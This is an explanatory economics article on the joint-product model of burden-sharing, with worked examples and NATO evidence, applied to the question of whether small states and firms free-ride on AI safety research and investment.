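# The joint-product model of burden-sharing and contributions to AI safety

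## Why are small actors expected to free-ride on AI safety?

The joint-product model is an economic account of how members of a group divide the cost of something that benefits them all. Economists have used it mostly to study military alliances, where one country's army protects its allies as well as itself. It grew out of a simpler model, which predicts that small members will free-ride, leaving the large ones to pay. The joint-product model adds benefits that only the contributor receives, which may give a small member its own reason to pay. Both models can also describe AI safety, the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence.

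### Public goods and free riding

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it, and one person's use of it does not leave less for others. Clean air is the usual example. A loaf of bread is the opposite, since it feeds only the person who eats it.

The economist Mancur Olson analysed how groups behave when they want such a good. His economics dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) uses the example of farmers who grow the same crop and would all gain from a tariff on imports. A farm organisation could lobby for the tariff if the farmers paid dues. But the tariff would raise the crop's price for every farmer, member or not, and one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether it passes.

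Suppose there are a hundred farmers, the dues are $100, and each payment improves the chance of a tariff by an amount worth $10 to every farmer. A farmer who pays gives up $100 and gets back $10, whatever the other ninety-nine do. So nobody pays, although each would be $900 better off if all of them did. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no one gains by changing only their own, even if everyone would gain by changing together. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others.

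Unlike these farmers, who are many and equal, countries in an alliance are few and very unequal, and one of them may value the good highly enough to buy it alone.

### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) tried to explain why the larger members of NATO spent higher percentages of their income on defence than the smaller members did. They used an example of two hypothetical allies to show that national interest alone could produce this pattern, which some observers had attributed to American moral superiority.

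Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis face the same enemy and pay the same price for a unit of defence, which protects them both. Big Atlantis values defence more because it has more to protect. Olson and Zeckhauser draw this with curves, but it can also be shown with simple numbers. Suppose that a unit costs 4 and that, when the alliance has *q* units, one more is worth 12 − *q* to Big Atlantis and half of that to Little Atlantis. Each country buys until the next unit is worth no more than it costs. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 8 units and Little Atlantis would buy 4.

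Now they form an alliance. If both kept their old forces, there would be 12 units, and a further unit would be worth nothing to either. Big Atlantis therefore cuts back until the total reaches 8. At that level, one more unit is worth 2 to Little Atlantis but costs 4, so Little Atlantis has no reason to buy any defence. In the only Nash equilibrium, Big Atlantis buys 8 units and Little Atlantis buys none. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". The prediction that large actors bear a more than proportional share of the cost has since been called the exploitation hypothesis.

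The all-or-nothing result ignores income effects, meaning how a country's demand for more defence changes with what it has already given up. Olson and Zeckhauser include these effects and find a milder version of the result. Suppose two countries have identical citizens with identical incomes, but Big Atlantis has twice as many citizens as Little Atlantis. Suppose also that each pays in proportion, so Big Atlantis provides twice as much defence. Every citizen in either country has then given up the same amount and enjoys the same protection, and would pay the same for a little more. Because Big Atlantis has twice as many citizens, an extra unit is worth twice as much to it, at the same cost. Big Atlantis will therefore want to buy more, or Little Atlantis less, and the proportional split will not last.

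The alliance also ends up with too little defence in total. At 8 units, one more would be worth 4 to Big Atlantis and 2 to Little Atlantis, 6 together against a cost of 4. In general, each contributor stops where its own marginal benefit (MB) equals the marginal cost (MC) of another unit, whereas the group as a whole would want

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB<sub>N</sub> = MC.

Olson and Zeckhauser allow one exception to the unequal split, though it does not remove the shortfall. If a country spends all of any extra income on defence, it has no incentive to cut back when allies protect it for free. They think all-out war comes close to this, and note that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew.

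### Which parts of AI safety are public goods?

Whether the argument applies to AI depends on what kind of good AI safety is, and that differs between parts of AI safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, applies the two standard tests: whether a provider can exclude those who do not pay, and whether one party's use leaves less for others. The table applies the same tests, but its last row departs from the paper's classification.

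| Part of AI safety | Can the provider withhold it? | Does one party's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No |
| Published methods for evaluating models | No | No |
| Fewer accidents that cross borders | No | No |
| Unpublished methods and tools | Yes, for a time | No |
| Computing power, funding, expert staff | Yes | Yes |
| A product's reliability for its own buyers | Yes | Hardly |

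Safety work thus uses ordinary private goods as inputs, but much of its output is a public good. A laboratory that develops a better way to interpret a model's internal workings may withhold it for a while, but Blomquist and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread because open publication has been the norm in the field. They also warn that some safety research makes systems more capable. A state may then prefer to keep the results to itself, and a contributor may benefit from the work in ways that others do not.

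The reliability of an AI system is a private benefit as far as it serves the buyer and a public good as far as it protects everybody else, so Blomquist and colleagues' decision to count basic reliability among the public goods seems too broad. A company that sells a dependable model can charge for it, and those who do not buy it go without. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain that customers who can see that a product is safe will pay more for it, and those who can see that it is not will go elsewhere, so the firm recovers at least part of what it spent. The market does much less for bystanders. Their example is a brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 cars in 2018. Such a fault endangers drivers and also pedestrians, who do not pay Volkswagen for good brakes.

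The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that firms have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the harm to the victim doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Competition further weakens the incentive to take precautions, because a firm that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

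More specialised work reaches a similar conclusion. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes robustness as a public good whose benefits spread across many parties while the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, and suggests that too little of it is probably done. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) suggests that underinvestment is not universal. In its game-theoretic model, one company supplies a language model to several firms that build competing products on it. These firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not capture the full gain from its own spending.

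*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that some safety advances give so little competitive edge that rivals can share them without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information. But an advance that gives no competitive edge also offers its maker little private reward for producing it.

So far, this section has covered why actors in general might spend too little. The prediction that small actors will spend the least relative to their size depends on the further step in the Atlantis example. AI development is lopsided enough for the comparison. By a count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, the United States and China produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024. A small state can read the safety research that laboratories in those countries publish, borrow their test methods, and benefit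 from any resulting reduction in accidents, while its own spending would barely change the total. The same is true of a small firm next to a giant one. Blomquist and colleagues expect that great powers may act as a "privileged group", Olson's term for members with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever the others do. Big Atlantis is in this position. However, the prediction about small actors is deduced from a theory of alliances, not from evidence about AI.

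### What the prediction assumes

The prediction that small actors will free-ride depends on five assumptions: members have the same tastes, they face the same costs, their contributions simply add up, they choose simultaneously, and contributing brings no private benefit. Each assumption is doubtful for AI, but not all of these doubts give reason to expect small actors to contribute more.

Equal tastes means that citizens with the same income value the public good equally, whichever country they live in. Without this assumption, a country's size and income can be poor guides to its demand for the good. Olson and Zeckhauser call a member "larger" if it places a higher absolute value on the good, and national income is only a proxy for that value. A country on the enemy's border may want more defence than a richer one far away. Likewise, a small state whose government is unusually worried about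 AI could count as large, and the model would then predict that it contributes heavily.

A small actor that can produce safety research cheaply may find it worthwhile to supply some even when a larger, less efficient actor does not. Olson and Zeckhauser grant that conventional forces are relatively cheap until spending on them passes a few per cent of national income, which keeps small allies' spending above the very low level that their model implies. They doubt that cost differences are large enough to overturn the general result.

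Under the adding-up assumption, a unit from one contributor is as good as a unit from any other. Blomquist and colleagues describe two situations where this fails. In the first, safety depends on the weakest link, because careless development in one country endangers all. Big Atlantis then cannot make up for what Little Atlantis neglects, so free riding is much less attractive. In the second, a single best effort is enough, such as one breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended. This strengthens the case for leaving the work to whoever has the most resources.

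Simultaneous choice means that each actor takes the others' contributions as given and does not try to influence them. Real governments and firms watch each other and bargain. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that the small ally usually has the stronger bargaining position. The large country cannot credibly threaten to withdraw, since it would suffer most from doing so, and even a successful threat would gain it only a small extra contribution from a small ally. In AI, firms that watch each other might show restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose over time how fast to develop, knowing that a disaster would end the profits of both. When the firms are level, both pause as long as their systems are not too far ahead of what safety measures can handle, and both race once their systems are too far ahead. Since that result concerns evenly matched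 firms, it offers little guidance on how a small actor would treat a large one.

The last assumption is that contributors get nothing from their contribution except their share of the common benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser knew this was false even for NATO. Portugal raised troops for its own purposes, to suppress the independence movement in Angola, but those troops may also have strengthened the alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that such private benefits make the shortfall smaller and the split less unequal, and the joint-product model builds on this idea.

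### Three meanings of "more than its share"

The claim that a small actor gives more than its share can mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Giving "more than its share" can mean giving more than a member's share of the group's total size. Suppose an alliance has two members, and Little Atlantis has half the population and income of Big Atlantis. Little Atlantis then has a third of the alliance's total, so it gives more than its share in this sense if it pays more than a third of the bill. Economists make the same comparison using a member's burden, which is its contribution divided by a stated measure of size such as GDP, revenue or computing power.

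The pure public-good model predicts that Little Atlantis will contribute nothing, so even one unit would exceed the prediction. People often contribute something when the model predicts they won't. *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reports eleven related experiments with various groups of subjects, and the results cast doubt on the strong form of the free-rider hypothesis. A small contribution where the model predicts none is therefore weak evidence that private benefits motivated it.

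Or it can mean more than the actor's own total benefit justifies. This would be a real sacrifice, because the actor would be better off giving less even counting all its public and private gains. Olson and Zeckhauser use a looser standard, which compares a member's share of the costs with its share of the benefits. Big Atlantis pays too much by that standard, since it covers the whole cost and gets two-thirds of the benefit, but it would be worse off if it bought any less.

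Suppose that Big Atlantis keeps its 8 units and Little Atlantis buys 2 more. Little Atlantis now pays a fifth of the bill, which is less than its third of total size but more than the zero that the model predicts. It also spends more than it gains, because the 2 units cost it 8 and provide extra protection worth only 3.5 to it (2 for the first unit and 1.5 for the second). If the units also brought it a private benefit worth 6, the purchase would be worthwhile and there would be no sacrifice to explain, although its burden relative to its size would still be only half that of Big Atlantis.

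Below, "more than its share" means more than an actor's share of total size, unless otherwise stated. The exploitation hypothesis is reversed only if small actors carry a higher burden than large ones. In the example, Little Atlantis would have to buy more than 4 units when its ally buys 8, and anything less would only narrow the gap.

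## How can private benefits reverse the prediction?

In the farmers' example, nobody paid the dues, because paying $100 raised a farmer's expected gain from a tariff by only $10. Suppose the farm organisation also offers its members a $95 discount on crop insurance. Each farmer now gets $105 in benefits for $100 in dues, and so has a reason to join. The discount works because the organisation can withhold it from non-members, which it cannot do with the tariff. In the joint-product model, every contribution likewise produces a public benefit for everyone and a private benefit for the contributor.

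A private benefit can therefore lead an actor to contribute when it would otherwise free-ride. It is less clear how private benefits could make small actors contribute more for their size than large ones, because large actors can receive them too.

### How the model developed

Olson and Zeckhauser left private benefits, such as those Portugal gained in Angola, outside their formal model. A year later, in *Sharing the Defense Burden Among Western Allies* (1967), Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou dropped the assumption that an alliance produces only a pure public good. *Burden sharing in NATO* (2003) credits him and several later writers with showing that free riding weakens as private benefits make up a larger share of what an alliance produces.

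Sandler and Cauley argued in *On the Economic Theory of Alliances* (1975) that some defence spending is an impure public good, meaning that a provider can at least partly withhold the protection or that one ally's use of it leaves less for another. Sandler developed the idea in *Impurity of Defense* (1977). An army covering a longer border is spread more thinly, so an ally with a long exposed border weakens the others' protection unless it contributes more troops.

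In *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, Sandler and Murdoch (2000) divide what armed forces produce into three kinds of benefit. Deterrence is a pure public good if the threat of retaliation covers every ally. Protection during a war is an impure public good, because troops who hold one part of the front cannot hold another. Some benefits go to one ally alone, as when Britain fought terrorism in Northern Ireland or kept forces in the Falklands. The mix depends on the weapons. A government can't use strategic nuclear missiles against insurgents or for disaster relief, so nearly all of their benefit is public, whereas conventional forces can serve many national purposes.

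Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, generalized the model. It applies to military alliances and to anything else that gives the buyer both private and public benefits, such as gifts to charity that please the donor as well as helping others.

### When does an actor stop contributing?

The derivation below uses the notation from Todd Sandler and Keith Hartley's 2001 version of the model. Cornes and Sandler derive the same condition using different symbols.

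An actor, which may be a country or a company, has an income *I*. It buys *q* units of effort at a price of *p* each and has *c* = *I* − *pq* left for everything else. Each unit of effort yields α units of a private benefit *x* and β units of a public benefit *Z*. The actor also enjoys spillins, the public benefit that comes from other actors' contributions. With *R* for the spillins,

*x* = α*q* and *Z* = β*q* + *R*.

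As in the Atlantis example, the actor takes the others' contributions as fixed when it chooses its own. One more unit of effort costs it *p* and brings α more units of *x* and β more units of *Z*. What these are worth to the actor depends on its marginal rates of substitution. MRS(*x*) is the amount of money that it would give up for one more unit of the private benefit, and MRS(*Z*) is the amount that it would give up for one more unit of the public benefit. The actor goes on contributing as long as the extra unit is worth more than it costs, and stops where

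αMRS(*x*) + βMRS(*Z*) = *p*.

The same result follows from calculus. The actor chooses *q* to maximise utility *U*(*I* − *pq*, α*q*, β*q* + *R*). Setting the derivative to zero gives α*U*<sub>x</sub> + β*U*<sub>Z</sub> = *pU*<sub>c</sub>, where each subscripted *U* is the extra utility from a little more of that item. Dividing by *U*<sub>c</sub> expresses this in money terms, since MRS(*x*) is *U*<sub>x</sub>/*U*<sub>c</sub> and MRS(*Z*) is *U*<sub>Z</sub>/*U*<sub>c</sub>.

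Suppose a company develops and publishes safety tests for AI models, and each unit of effort costs $100 and yields 2 units of customers' trust and 5 units of public safety. When the next unit of trust is worth $40 to the company and the next unit of public safety is worth $4, another unit of effort brings it $80 + $20 = $100, which only equals the cost, so it stops there. Public safety covers only a fifth of that cost, so if the tests didn't also earn customers' trust, the company would have stopped earlier or never started.

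If α is zero, contributing brings no private benefit, the condition reduces to βMRS(*Z*) = *p*, and the model is Olson and Zeckhauser's. If β is zero, effort is a private purchase like the loaf of bread. Other people's purchases don't affect what the actor's own purchase is worth to the actor, so nobody can free-ride.

Between these extremes, the group usually still gets too little of the public benefit, as the two Atlantises did. Sandler and Murdoch expect this shortfall to shrink as the private part of the benefit grows, because the actor then takes more of the total benefit into account.

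### Why one actor's effort can encourage another's

In the pure public-good model, spillins give an actor a reason to contribute less, since they already provide some of the public good it wants. Cornes and Sandler found that spillins can instead lead the actor to contribute more when the private and public benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. To test for this, they suppose that the public benefit increases while the actor gives up just enough money to be no better off than before. If the actor would then pay more for the private benefit, the two are complements.

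Suppose that α and β are both 1 and a unit of effort costs 8. An actor has stopped where the next unit of private benefit is worth 3 to it and the next unit of public benefit is worth 5. Its allies then contribute more. The public benefit is now more plentiful, so another unit is worth only 4. If the private benefit is still worth 3, the sum is 7 and the actor cuts back. But if the allies' effort has raised the value of the private benefit to 5, the sum is 9, and the actor contributes more than before. Leaving aside the effect of being better off, spillins raise an actor's effort when

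α × (rise in MRS(*x*)) > β × (fall in MRS(*Z*)).

Cornes and Sandler's military example is NATO's doctrine of flexible response, which committed the alliance to answer an attack in measured steps, beginning with conventional forces, instead of relying on nuclear weapons from the start. The different kinds of force then had to work together, so each made the others more useful.

Free protection can also raise an actor's effort by making it better off, if it spends enough of what it saves on more protection of its own. *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model* (1994), by the same two economists, confirms that complements can raise effort without this income effect.

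Complements also weaken the usual link between group size and free riding. Cornes and Sandler measure free riding by dividing what each member contributes by what each would contribute if all did what was best for the group. In one of their diagrams, this ratio rises as the group grows from two members to four, so free riding falls, because each newcomer's effort encourages the others to contribute. They don't claim that this is typical. They conclude that with joint products, a larger group may make free riding either worse or better.

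A small actor gets nearly all of its public benefit from other actors' contributions, known as spillins. If the private and public products are complements, a large neighbour's spending may lead the small actor to contribute more instead of less. That could narrow the gap between their burdens. Either burden could still be the heavier one, since the large actor may respond to the small one's spending in the same way.

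They also show that two actors with the same income and tastes can settle into a stable pattern in which one contributes a lot and the other little, each responding sensibly to what it expects from the other. So a small country that contributes more than a similar neighbour isn't necessarily getting a larger private benefit.

### Why a high excludable share is not enough

Sandler and Murdoch describe the mix of benefits by the excludable share, which is the fraction of total benefits that a provider can withhold from those who don't contribute. As this share rises, each ally has to pay for its own protection whatever its economic size, and the costs allies bear match the benefits they receive more closely. Sandler and Murdoch therefore expect the exploitation hypothesis to hold less well, but they do not predict that small allies will bear the heavier burden.

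Suppose again that Big Atlantis has twice as many citizens as Little Atlantis and that both countries contribute in proportion to population. Each contribution now also brings a private benefit, which the contributing country shares among its own citizens. Citizens of the two countries are then equally well off, and one more unit of private benefit is worth the same to both countries. One more unit of public protection is still worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, so Big Atlantis has the stronger reason to contribute more.

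This difference matters less as the private part of the benefit grows. When the benefit is wholly private, the difference disappears and the two countries carry equal burdens. As long as private benefits are proportional to size, a high excludable share therefore pushes burdens towards proportionality but not past it.

The prediction reverses only if small actors get larger private benefits, relative to their size, than large actors do. Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, point to Greece and Turkey, whose old grievances against each other give them a reason to arm that most of their richer NATO allies lack.

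### What unequal tastes can do

Buchholz and Sandler keep the Nash equilibrium of the older theory but drop the assumption that everyone has the same tastes and costs. In their main examples, three contributors have incomes of 1, 2 and 3, which they divide between private consumption *y* and a public good *G*. Each contributor's utility is *y* × *G*<sup>t</sup>, where *t* measures the strength of its taste for the public good. When a unit of the public good costs 1, a contributor gives until its private consumption falls to *G*/*t*, so a contributor with a stronger taste for the public good keeps less.

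With equal tastes (*t* = 1 for all three), the contributions are 0, 1/3 and 4/3, for a total of 5/3. The poorest gives none of its income, the middle one a sixth and the richest four-ninths, which is Olson's prediction in its classic form.

Buchholz and Sandler then give the poorest the strongest taste, with *t* = 1, 1/3 and 1/6 from poorest to richest. The contributions become 2/5, 1/5 and 0, so the poorest gives 40% of its income, the middle one gives 10%, and the richest free-rides.

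The poorest contributor has the same taste in both examples and gives more in the second only because the other two care less and give less. The total falls from 5/3 to 3/5. A small actor can therefore carry the heaviest burden in a group that now provides much less of the public good.

In these examples, a contributor with income *w* keeps *G*/*t*, so it gives away a fraction 1 − *G*/(*tw*) of its income. This burden rises with the product of taste and income, so a contributor with a third of another's income needs more than three times the taste to carry the heavier burden.

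Lower costs can have the same effect. Buchholz and Sandler restore equal tastes but let the poorest contributor produce a full unit of the public good per unit spent, while the other two produce 1/3 and 1/6. The poorest then spends 4/9, the middle one 1/3, and the richest nothing. (For the middle one, the paper prints 1/6, which is the fraction of its income that it spends.)

The joint-product model represents private benefits as a case of stronger taste. It adds a term *b* × *h*(*z*) to each contributor's utility, where *z* is its own contribution, *h* rises with *z* at a decreasing rate, and *b* is the strength of the private benefit. A contributor with a higher *b* gets more back for each unit of private consumption it gives up, so it contributes more. The proof assumes equal incomes, so it establishes the direction of the effect but not when the effect is strong enough to outweigh a difference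 in size.

### Size against private benefit

The following example does not come from the literature. It makes one actor ten times the size of the other and varies the private benefits that each receives. A unit of effort costs 1, and each actor's utility is

money left + *s* ln *G* + *k* ln *q*,

where *G* is the total of both actors' contributions, *q* is the actor's own contribution and ln is the natural logarithm. The number *s* stands for size and sets how much the actor values the public benefit. The number *k* sets how much it values the private benefit. One more unit brings a public benefit worth *s*/*G* and a private benefit worth *k*/*q*, so the joint-product condition for an actor that contributes becomes

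*s*/*G* + *k*/*q* = 1.

An actor would spend *s* if it were alone and cared only about the public benefit, and *k* if it cared only about the private benefit.

The large actor has *s* = 10 and the small one has *s* = 1. An actor's burden is its contribution divided by *s*. Rearranging the condition gives *q* = *k* ÷ (1 − *s*/*G*), and the two contributions must add up to *G*. If both actors have *k* = 2, these equations reduce to *G*² − 15*G* + 32 = 0, so the total is about 12.42. The other cases work the same way, except that an actor without a private benefit contributes nothing if *G* is larger than its *s*. The table gives the rounded results.

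| Who gets a private benefit? | *k* (large, small) | Contributions (large, small) | Burdens (large, small) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither actor | 0, 0 | 10, 0 | 1, 0 | 10 |
| Both, in proportion to size | 5, 0.5 | 14.65, 0.54 | 1.46, 0.54 | 15.18 |
| Both, in equal amounts | 2, 2 | 10.25, 2.18 | 1.02, 2.18 | 12.42 |
| Only the small actor | 0, 1 | 8.89, 1.11 | 0.89, 1.11 | 10 |

Without private benefits, the large actor pays for everything, as Big Atlantis did.

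Private benefits proportional to size lead the small actor to contribute, but its burden is only about a third of the large actor's. Making these benefits ten times stronger (*k* = 50 for the large actor and 5 for the small one) brings the burdens to about 5.9 and 5.1, respectively. The burdens get closer as private benefits grow, but the small actor's never exceeds the large actor's.

When both actors get the same private benefit, the small actor's burden is about twice the large one's. The small actor still contributes much less in absolute terms, but it is only a tenth the size. Some private benefits may be roughly equal in this way. A committee seat, for example, may be worth as much to a small country as to a large one.

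The burdens also reverse, though by a smaller margin, when only the small actor gets a private benefit. In that case, its contribution adds nothing to the total.

### How large must the private benefit be?

The subscripts S and L mark the small and the large actor. Dividing each contribution by size gives a burden of (*k*/*s*) ÷ (1 − *s*/*G*). If both actors get some private benefit, the small actor therefore carries the heavier burden when

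(*k*<sub>S</sub>/*s*<sub>S</sub>) ÷ (*k*<sub>L</sub>/*s*<sub>L</sub>) > (1 − *s*<sub>S</sub>/*G*) ÷ (1 − *s*<sub>L</sub>/*G*).

The left side compares the two actors' private benefits relative to their size. The right side is always above 1 because *s*<sub>S</sub> is smaller than *s*<sub>L</sub>, so equal private benefits relative to size are never enough to reverse the prediction.

The public benefit covers a fraction *s*/*G* of the cost of an actor's last unit, and the private benefit has to cover the rest. When both actors have *k* = 2, the public benefit covers about 80% of this cost for the large actor and 8% for the small one. The private benefit therefore has to cover about 20% for the large actor and 92% for the small one, which makes the right side of the condition about 4.7. The left side is 10, so the condition holds.

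This condition is awkward to use because *G* itself depends on the private benefits. *G* drops out at the tipping point, where the burdens are equal. If both actors have burden *b*, the total is *b*(*s*<sub>L</sub> + *s*<sub>S</sub>), and each actor's condition becomes *k*/*s* = *b* − *s*/(*s*<sub>L</sub> + *s*<sub>S</sub>). Subtracting one actor's equation from the other's removes *b* as well. As long as the large actor contributes something, the burdens reverse when

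*k*<sub>S</sub>/*s*<sub>S</sub> − *k*<sub>L</sub>/*s*<sub>L</sub> > (*s*<sub>L</sub> − *s*<sub>S</sub>) ÷ (*s*<sub>L</sub> + *s*<sub>S</sub>).

For sizes of 10 and 1, the right side is 9/11, or about 0.82. If the large actor gets no private benefit, the small one needs a *k* above 0.82, which means it must be willing to spend for private reasons about four-fifths of what it would spend on the public good if it were alone. If the large actor has *k* = 2, the small one needs a *k* of about 1.02, roughly half the large actor's in absolute terms.

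The right side never reaches 1, however large the gap in size, so a very small actor needs only a very small private benefit in absolute terms. If the small actor had *s* = 0.1 and the large one got no private benefit, a *k* of about 0.1 would be enough. Private benefits that do not shrink with the contributor's size are therefore the most promising source of reversals, and they affect the smallest contributors most.

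### Does the small actor's effort raise the total?

When only the small actor gets a private benefit, it contributes 1.11 units and the large actor cuts its contribution from 10 units to 8.89. The large actor cares only about the total and wants it to be 10 units, so it contributes one unit less for every unit the small actor supplies. The total would rise only if the small actor supplied more than 10 units by itself.

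Cornes and Sandler derive the same one-for-one cutback for any actor that gets no private benefit and whose demand for the public good does not change with its wealth. They relate it to a wider result that the economist Peter Warr published in 1981. If people contribute to a pure public good, moving income between them leaves total contributions unchanged, because those who gain income contribute more and those who lose it contribute less by the same amount. When contributing also brings private benefits, the total depends on how income is distributed among them.

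A private benefit for the large actor makes the cutback smaller. The large actor can get public benefits from the small actor's effort, but its private benefit comes only from its own effort. If the large actor has *k* = 2 and the small actor gets no private benefit, the large actor contributes 12 units and the small actor contributes none. If the small actor also has *k* = 2, it contributes 2.18 units, the large actor cuts back by 1.75, and the total rises by only 0.42. About four-fifths of the small actor's contribution replaces effort the large actor would otherwise have made.

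The exact figures, the size of the cutback and both formulas for a reversal depend on the chosen utility function. In this example, an actor's wealth has no effect on its demand for the public good. If it did, the large actor would normally spend part of its gain from the small actor's contribution on the public good, so it would cut back by less than one for one. The logarithm also makes the first bit of private benefit extremely valuable, so any actor with a *k* above zero contributes something. With another function, a weak private benefit might not lead to any contribution. The example also rules out complements, since the value of the private benefit does not depend on the total, so no actor responds to spillins by contributing more.

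The finding that proportional private benefits cannot reverse the burdens is more general, because the argument about the citizens of the two Atlantises does not depend on logarithms. It assumes only that people in both countries have the same incomes and tastes, that a country becomes less willing to contribute as its own burden rises, and that contributions simply add up, as the rest of the example also assumes.

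### Is a contributor that gets its money back "exploited"?

Buchholz and Sandler write that contributors with high private benefits are exploited by those with low ones. In ordinary speech, "exploited" is an odd word for someone who gets a good return on their money. Even without private benefits, their "exploited" contributors are not always worse off than the others. In their example with equal tastes, the richest contributor pays four times as much as the middle one, yet both end up with the same private consumption and the same amount of the public good. The poorest pays nothing and is worse off than either.

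The word "exploitation" fits better when contributors have the same income and tastes and differ only in productivity. The more productive contributor then spends more and ends up worse off than the less productive one, which Buchholz and Sandler call the "curse of being more productive".

Olson and Zeckhauser's standard compares an actor's share of the costs with its share of the benefits, so the result depends on which benefits count. When both actors have *k* = 2, the small one pays about 18% of the total cost and gets about 9% of the public benefit, so it looks exploited if only the public benefit counts. But it would have spent 2 units for the private benefit alone, and the public benefit leads it to spend only 0.18 units more. The large actor would also have spent 2 units for its private benefit, and the public benefit leads it to spend 8.25 more.

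Relative to size, the large actor's extra spending for the public good is therefore more than four times the small one's. This is only one way to divide a contribution between two motives, but it suggests that the large actor can still spend disproportionately for the public good even when the small actor bears the heavier total burden for its size. Olson and Zeckhauser explained NATO's unequal burdens without appealing to American moral superiority, and a small actor's heavy burden may likewise reflect private benefits rather than greater virtue.

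## Does the model predict who pays in military alliances?

NATO is the best test of the theory because its members differ greatly in size and have published their military spending for decades. The exploitation hypothesis predicts that larger members will spend a higher share of their income on defence, unless private benefits weaken or reverse the pattern.

### Portugal and the first test

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by national income in 1964 and again by the share of that income they spent on defence. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.490, so larger members tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The United States spent 9.0%, and Luxembourg, the smallest member, spent 1.7%.

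This result was less conclusive than its later fame suggests. Olson and Zeckhauser used a one-tailed test, which checks only for a positive correlation, and their correlation of 0.490 was significant at the usual 5% level. It would have fallen just short of significance in a two-tailed test, which also allows for small members paying more.

Portugal weakened the predicted pattern more than any other member, and it also had the most obvious private reason to arm, its war in Angola. In 1964 it ranked thirteenth in size but second in burden, at 7.7% of income. Without Portugal, that year's correlation would be 0.73. Olson and Zeckhauser use the Angola campaign as an example of a private benefit without connecting it to this ranking, but their figures suggest a connection. In 1960, the year before the war began, Portugal's military budget was about 4.5% of its national income, which put it ninth.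 The two years use different measures of income, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of seven places.

Private benefits did not always have this effect. Olson and Zeckhauser also compared what each of 97 United Nations members paid in 1961 with its normal assessment. Members that fall behind may lose prestige and membership rights, so paying brings a private benefit. Even so, larger countries tended to meet their assessments more fully, with a correlation of 0.404.

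### When small allies paid more

The pattern reversed for NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots. Members with higher national incomes tended to spend a smaller share of their income on it, with a correlation of −0.538 between income and share. The table shows the shares for five members, calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's 1960 figures.

| Member | Share of members' total income | Share of total military budgets | Share of infrastructure costs |
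|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Denmark | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Portugal | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

For each dollar of national income, Norway paid about seven times as much towards infrastructure as the United States did. Portugal came second to last.

Olson and Zeckhauser give three reasons. The most important, in their view, is that the members had negotiated what percentage of the costs each would pay. Suppose a pipeline costs $100 million and is worth $3 million to Norway. Norway would never build it alone, but if it pays only 2.2% of the cost, it gains from the project and has no reason to refuse. The other two reasons are private benefits. The facilities were all in continental Europe, and the host countries earned foreign currency from them and eventually owned them. Infrastructure was also a very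 small part of the cost of defence, so a small country could gain prestige cheaply by offering to pay a larger percentage.

Cost sharing removes the tendency for large members to pay more than their share, but it does not by itself make small members pay more than theirs. Olson and Zeckhauser point to the private benefits to explain that. However, they did not measure prestige separately from the local benefits, and the percentages were negotiated. The small members may have paid more because they wanted the facilities, wanted the credit, or bargained badly. The case shows that a reversal can happen, but it is weak evidence that prestige can produce one.

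### How economists test for private benefits

A weak correlation between size and burden could have many causes, so economists have looked for more direct signs of private benefits.

One test compares how a country's defence spending responds to extra income and to extra spending by its allies. If defence is a pure public good, an extra dollar of allied spending makes a country as well off as a gift of a dollar would. Suppose the country would spend 5 cents of any extra dollar of income on defence. When its allies spend another dollar, it wants 5 cents more defence in total but has already received a dollar's worth, so it cuts its own spending by 95 cents. The two responses, a rise of 5 cents and a cut of 95, must differ by exactly a dollar. The joint-product model does not require this, because an ally's dollar does not bring the country the private benefit that its own dollar would.

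The pure public-good model is therefore a special case of the joint-product model, or "nested" in it. An F-test checks whether dropping the one-dollar rule improves the fit to the data by more than chance would. Sandler and Murdoch set up this comparison in 1990 for ten NATO allies over 1956–87. If the rule fails, defence is not behaving as a pure public good, but the test does not identify which private benefit is responsible.

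Another test checks whether burdens match benefits. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, trace it to a 1980 paper by Sandler and John Forbes. Nobody can observe what protection is worth to each country, so Sandler and Forbes estimated it from what each country had to protect. They averaged an ally's shares of NATO's total GDP, population and exposed borders. If private benefits are important, this average should be close to the ally's share of NATO's military spending.

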